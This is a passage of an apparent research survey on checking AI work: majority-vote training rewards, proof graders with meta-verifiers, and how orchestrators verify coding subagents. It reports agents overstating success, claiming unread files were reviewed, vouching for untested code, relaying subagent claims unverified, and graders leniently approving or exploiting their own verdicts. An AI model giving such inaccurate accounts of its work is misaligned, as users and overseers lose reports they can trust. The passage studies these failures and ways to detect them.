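δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, and *G* is larger when the model is less confident at the start. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In a small language model, removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's forecasts of which runs would collapse were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

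### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Majority votes can be wrong on many problems and still train a model in the right direction, because each training step combines adjustments from many problems. Over 256 problems, adjustments that share a direction add up to 256 times a single adjustment, while unrelated ones add up to only about 16 times, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems.

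In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the direction of training steps based on votes with that of steps based on true labels. They used the *cosine*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for sampling noise, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for all five small models they tested.

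They then flipped some of the true labels. Flipping 20% at random left the training direction intact, but flipping 20% by a rule based on answer length lowered its cosine with the correct direction to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine fell to −0.13, so training pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

A reviewer can miss an error that every copy makes on one problem, yet that error may do little harm in training if the errors on other problems are unrelated to it, because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. This fits a surprising result from He and colleagues, who trained a model on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong and found that it still improved on other tests. Errors from a misconception that affects many problems do not cancel out.

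True labels still gave better results. After 20 training steps on Qwen3 4B, Wilson and colleagues measured these gains on 500 mathematics problems:

| Reward | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Gain in accuracy of a 64-answer majority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer that a vote would have found. Training on true labels did this too, and corrected many more of the majority's mistakes. The runs were too short to show the collapse that comes later in training, but the voting errors from successive steps already pointed slightly in the same direction.

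### Training a model to check

When checking is easy enough, a model can learn from its own verdicts without labels. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle in which they had to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Rewarding expressions that the model judged correct worked much better than rewarding its confidence. After about 200 steps the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but they later recovered. The researchers call this an external reward because arithmetic has a definite answer, but the model still did the checking, so the method depended on how well it could check. One small model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

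For harder tasks, researchers have used labels to train models to check answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is an early attempt to teach a model to revise its answers. The design of the reward matters in such training because, if only the final answer counts, a model can get the full reward by answering well the first time and never revising.

As discussed earlier, *Learning to Self-Verify* found that training a model to solve problems does not reliably improve its judgment of solutions. In the same study, Chen and colleagues tried the reverse. They labelled a model's own solutions by comparing them with reference answers, then trained the model only to judge whether its solutions were correct. This also made it better at solving problems.

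Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader had to list a proof's faults and give it a score, and its reward was higher the closer its score *s*′ was to the expert's score *s*:

reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

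A grader could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore had experts rate the grader's written analyses, and used these ratings to train a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults were real. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the figure is not independent evidence.

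They then used the grader to train a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof can earn up to 0.24 if the model honestly scores it 0, but it earns nothing if the model claims a score of 1.

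As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The grader analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault the grader reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. The procedure discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

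The final model wrote, graded and revised its own proofs, and kept searching until a proof passed all 64 checks or the search reached its limit. The experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that a trained model can usefully check its own proofs, but this model's training began with expert labels.

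### Errors that no grader recognises

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron system won gold at the Olympiad in 2026 in a similar way. Three versions of one model wrote and revised proofs, and two of them also graded proofs. A proof passed only if it received full marks in all 16 of their judgments. Much of the training data consisted of proof assessments by a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so again the model did not learn to check proofs from its own grades alone.

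The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point each on the other two. The system's own graders had estimated about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that assessed the proofs afterwards gave about the same total. Both groups of models gave too much credit on the two unsolved problems, which accounts for the whole difference. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share.

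More rounds of self-grading could reinforce such a blind spot. DeepSeek's automatic procedure gives a flawed proof a score of 1 if every analysis misses its error, and the next grader then learns to approve similar proofs. Training on expert labels can make a grader more skilful, and it can also make the grader stricter by penalising false approvals. Once experts have taught a grader to recognise a type of error, it can find that error in thousands of new proofs without further help. But if every copy accepts an error, identifying it takes a label or evidence from outside, such as an expert's score or a rejection by a proof checker.

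## What an orchestrator can catch in its subagents' work

Suppose a user of the web application in the opening example complains that invoices show the wrong due date. The orchestrator has to turn the complaint into instructions for a subagent, the subagent writes a patch, and the orchestrator decides whether to merge it. Errors can enter at each step, and a check that catches one kind of error often misses another.

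### From brief to acceptance

The orchestrator starts by writing a brief, the prompt that tells the subagent what to do. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the subagent doesn't see the orchestrator's conversation, so the brief has to include any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs. The subagent also gets its tools and the project's standing instructions.

The subagent produces a patch, a record of every command and its result, and a summary. Only the summary reaches the orchestrator automatically. The patch is usually in the project's files, where the orchestrator can open it. The record stays in the subagent's context, but a developer's program can collect it and pass it to a checker.

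The summary contains only the subagent's claims, and the patch doesn't show whether anyone ran it. The record can show, for example, that the subagent last ran the tests before its final edit, so passing them is no evidence that the final version works.

Software that coordinates agents often treats a task as complete once the subagent's summary arrives. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes a *coordination contract*, which an agent fulfils by following a procedure and declaring that it has finished, from a *verification contract*, which requires evidence that the result is correct. In the paper's schematic example, a session is complete when its output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks are open, and the declaration has stayed the same over two iterations. A broken patch can meet all these conditions. Another component accepts the text "tests: pass" as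 proof, though the agent could have written it without running a test.

Tests that run automatically on each change are better evidence, but passing them doesn't show that they are sufficient or that the change does what the user wanted. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue, without measurements, that adding such tests makes human approval more of a formality when agents produce changes faster than people can understand them. Their distinction still holds, because an orchestrator that merges a patch based on a success report has evidence only that the procedure ended.

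### Five errors in one task

Suppose the user wants invoices to fall due ten days after sending. Five different things could go wrong:

- **Random slip:** the subagent writes "less than" in one condition where it should have written "at most".
- **Shared misreading:** the user means working days, but every copy assumes calendar days.
- **False premise:** the orchestrator's brief wrongly states that the database stores times in universal time, when it stores local time.
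- **Omitted requirement:** the user also wanted the new date in reminder emails, but the orchestrator left this out of the brief.
- **Overstated success:** the subagent reports that all tests pass, but it changed the code after running them, and the final version fails one.

In the table, the fresh copy and the different model review the patch using the same brief, and the second attempt also starts from that brief. Outside evidence includes test runs, stored data, the record of commands and the user's original request. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms and experiments described so far, not measured rates.

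| Error | Reading the summary | Fresh review by a copy | Second attempt by a copy | Review by a different model | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Unlikely: the subagent describes the code it meant to write | Often: the wrong condition is visible in the patch | Usually: a new run rarely repeats the slip, so the results differ | Often, if the model is skilled enough to notice the condition | Yes, if a test reaches that condition |
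| Shared misreading | Unlikely: the orchestrator reads "days" the same way | Unlikely: the reviewer makes the same assumption | Unlikely: both attempts count calendar days and agree | Possibly: it may read the request differently, but models share many errors | Yes, if the expected date comes from the user and not from a copy |
| False premise | Only if the subagent mentions conflicting data | Unlikely, unless the reviewer checks the premise itself | Unlikely: the new attempt starts from the same premise | Unlikely: it has the same brief | Yes: the stored times contradict the brief |
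| Omitted requirement | Possibly, if the orchestrator compares the summary with the user's request | Unlikely: the brief doesn't mention emails | Unlikely: the new attempt has the same gap | Unlikely: it doesn't know about the emails either | Yes, if the checker reads the original request |
| Overstated success | Unlikely: the summary contains the false claim | Partly: the reviewer may see the fault, but not when the tests ran | Partly: different results raise doubt, but don't show what the subagent did | Partly, for the same reason as a copy | Yes: the record shows the order of events, and a new test run fails |

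A second attempt can expose a slip, but it doesn't show which version is right, and it takes about as much work as the first. A suitable test takes less work and shows which one is right. To check for the shared misreading, the orchestrator could ask the user for an example, such as the due date of an invoice sent on a Friday.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, found a false premise of this kind in a system where an orchestrator plans a series of subtasks. One task was to summarise a month of customer complaints, which were split between a mailbox and a document database. With all three models tested, the initial plan missed at least one source. Every subtask ended with a report of success, so the orchestrator never revised the plan.

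The system did better when a subagent noticed a problem. If the subagent reported a missing input or an incorrect instruction, the planner could change the plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these reports and revisions resolved about half of such failures on tasks whose requirements or data were unknown at the start. A brief should therefore invite the subagent to report facts that contradict the brief.

One way to avoid omissions is to keep requirements in files that every reviewer can read. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studies Kleene, a review system that does this at the company GA technologies. Its reviewers start without seeing the orchestrator's conversation, and one of them reads rules that a language model extracted from human reviewers' past comments.

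To test how much the rules help, Asada and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review ten code changes that each contained something it should report. It met the criteria on three changes with no added knowledge, eight with the original human comments, and all ten with the extracted rule. The changes involved only five rules, and the difference between eight and ten could be chance.

Extra requirements can also cause false rejections. In five other changes, an exception to the rule applied. The model demanded a forbidden change in one of the five when given no added knowledge, in four when given the human comments, and in two when given the rule. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an orchestrator should pass on exceptions along with requirements.

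A reviewer won't necessarily apply a requirement that has been written down. Over 65 days of use at the company, 464 rules were available in at least one review session, but the reviewer never cited 205 of them as the reason for a comment. Some of these may not have been relevant to any change, and the records don't show which rules the reviewer opened.

### When a subagent overstates its success

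Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims when they report on real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' records and found at least one such claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted or corrected after a user's challenge, 69% overstated success.

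In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the file, so a check that only confirmed the edit would have supported its report.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents didn't cover at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose the gap.

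Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to use subagents increased coverage, but most reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. An orchestrator can also pass on a subagent's false claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

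Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted, though with so few reports the true rate of contradiction could be as high as 13%.

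A checker that can see the agent's record can catch many such claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that has GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. On 419 reports, its F1 score averaged 93% across the faithful and unfaithful classes. The same model with the same record scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The comparison may overstate the detector's advantage, because the same team designed its checklist and labelled the reports. Even a perfect detector would approve a truthful report about faulty work, such as a patch that counts the wrong kind of days.

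The Kaer experiments show what a copy can add by reading the work. The basic system accepted every success report without examining the output. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it completed 29 of 70 ordinary runs, and in about a third of the runs that ended with a wrong result, the subagents had reported success on every subtask.

Mallick and colleagues then used the same model as the planner to compare each output with the subtask's instructions and the user's task. If it rejected the output, the orchestrator revised the plan. With this check, 38 of the 70 runs were completed, nine more than before. That difference could be due to chance, because the runs were five repetitions of only 14 tasks. The check made little difference with two GPT-5.6 models, because their subagents rarely reported success on faulty work.

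Another orchestrator, Magentic-One, completed 59 of the 70 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It reads each reply before deciding the next step. The two systems differ in several ways, so reading the replies may explain only part of the advantage.

### Review systems at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineering account of using separate Claude agents to plan, build and evaluate applications. Agents tended to praise their own work, consistent with the bias seen when a model reviews work in the same context that produced it. A separate evaluator was still too lenient at first. It found real problems but then rationalized approving the work. An engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions before it graded reasonably.

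The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and checked it against criteria agreed with the builder beforehand. One part of a game-making program had 27 such criteria. In a later project, a music program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The specification required recording, and an evaluator that only looked at the screen could have missed that it didn't work.

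A single agent also built the game-making program, but its game didn't respond to the player's input. The three-agent version worked but cost more than 20 times as much. This is a single comparison, run by Anthropic itself, and the two setups differed in planning as well as evaluation. Anthropic kept technical detail out of the plans because a mistake there could spread to everything built on them. After a stronger model became available, the evaluator was worth its cost only on tasks at the limit of what the builder could do alone.

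*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. By the company's own figures, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people.

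These figures show that many of the model's objections to its own code are useful, but they don't show how many faulty changes it approved. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss more bugs, so the absence of comments is weaker evidence that code is correct than a comment is that it has a bug.

In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of bugs with a smaller reasoning budget, and the drop was larger for Codex's code than for human code. Shared errors could explain this, but the bugs in Codex's code may also have been harder for any reviewer to find. The test included only bugs that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, so it provides little evidence about errors that every version of the model misses.

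*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The agents revise each change until all the agent reviewers approve it, and human review is optional. Repeating reviews until they pass can let errors through. If revision leaves an error in place and each new review has an independent 60% chance of approving the change, the change has a 94% chance of approval within three rounds. The agents also have outside evidence, since they can run the application and read its logs and performance data. Lopopolo gives no defect rate, so it is unclear how well the reviews and outside evidence together catch errors.

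In Anthropic's Code Review product, several agents look for bugs in each pull request, and agents then verify the findings. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), after the company introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

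These are also company figures, and they leave out the false acceptance rate. The true share of incorrect findings may exceed 1%, since engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it. The system leaves the decision to approve changes to a person. These figures don't support letting an orchestrator treat a review without findings as approval.

### Which verdicts to check again

Getting outside evidence takes time and money, so an orchestrator may have to choose which verdicts to check. If several copies vote on a patch, one obvious option is to check the close votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this is the right choice and when it is worse than checking at random.

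In the model, nine workers each cast a yes-or-no vote. Normally, each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure such as a faulty source raises every worker's error rate to 80% or 90%. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict. The table compares ways to use the same number of checks. Close votes are those that split 5–4 or 6–3.

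| Worker error during a shared failure | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Error after checking close votes | Error after checking at random | Error after checking the most error-prone votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When the error rate in a shared failure is 80%, close votes are wrong about 15.9% of the time, more than the average of 11.57%, so checking them finds more errors than checking at random. At 90%, the workers are more likely to agree on the wrong answer, so close votes are wrong only 9.4% of the time. That is below the average of 11.75%, so random checks find more errors.

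Unanimous votes show why. In normal cases, all nine workers are right with a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13.4%. In a shared failure with 90% error, all nine are wrong with a probability of 0.9⁹, or 38.7%. Normal cases are nine times as common, so the share of unanimous votes that are wrong is:

0.1 × 0.387 / (0.1 × 0.387 + 0.9 × 0.134) ≈ 24.3%

The corresponding figure is 10% when the error rate in a shared failure is 80%. When that rate is 90%, unanimous votes are wrong most often, followed by 5–4 splits, which are wrong 20.8% of the time. The best policy is then to check both before the 6–3 splits, which are wrong only 4.2% of the time.

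These gains require a verifier that doesn't share the failure. Suppose the workers' error rate in a shared failure is 80% and the verifier is always wrong in those cases. Checking every verdict then gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% without checks. A copy that relies on the same faulty source could come close to this case, but a test whose expected result comes from the user would not.

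The orchestrator also needs the vote counts. If the nine workers report through three leads who each pass on only their group's majority verdict, the final verdict differs from a direct vote in 54 of the 512 possible voting patterns. In the 80% case, this raises the error rate from 11.57% to 12.42%, an increase that passing on the counts would avoid.

An orchestrator usually won't know how often its copies share a failure or how severe the failures are. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating the error rates by checking a sample of verdicts at every vote margin against trusted labels. That sample has to include unanimous approvals, because every copy may have made the same error.
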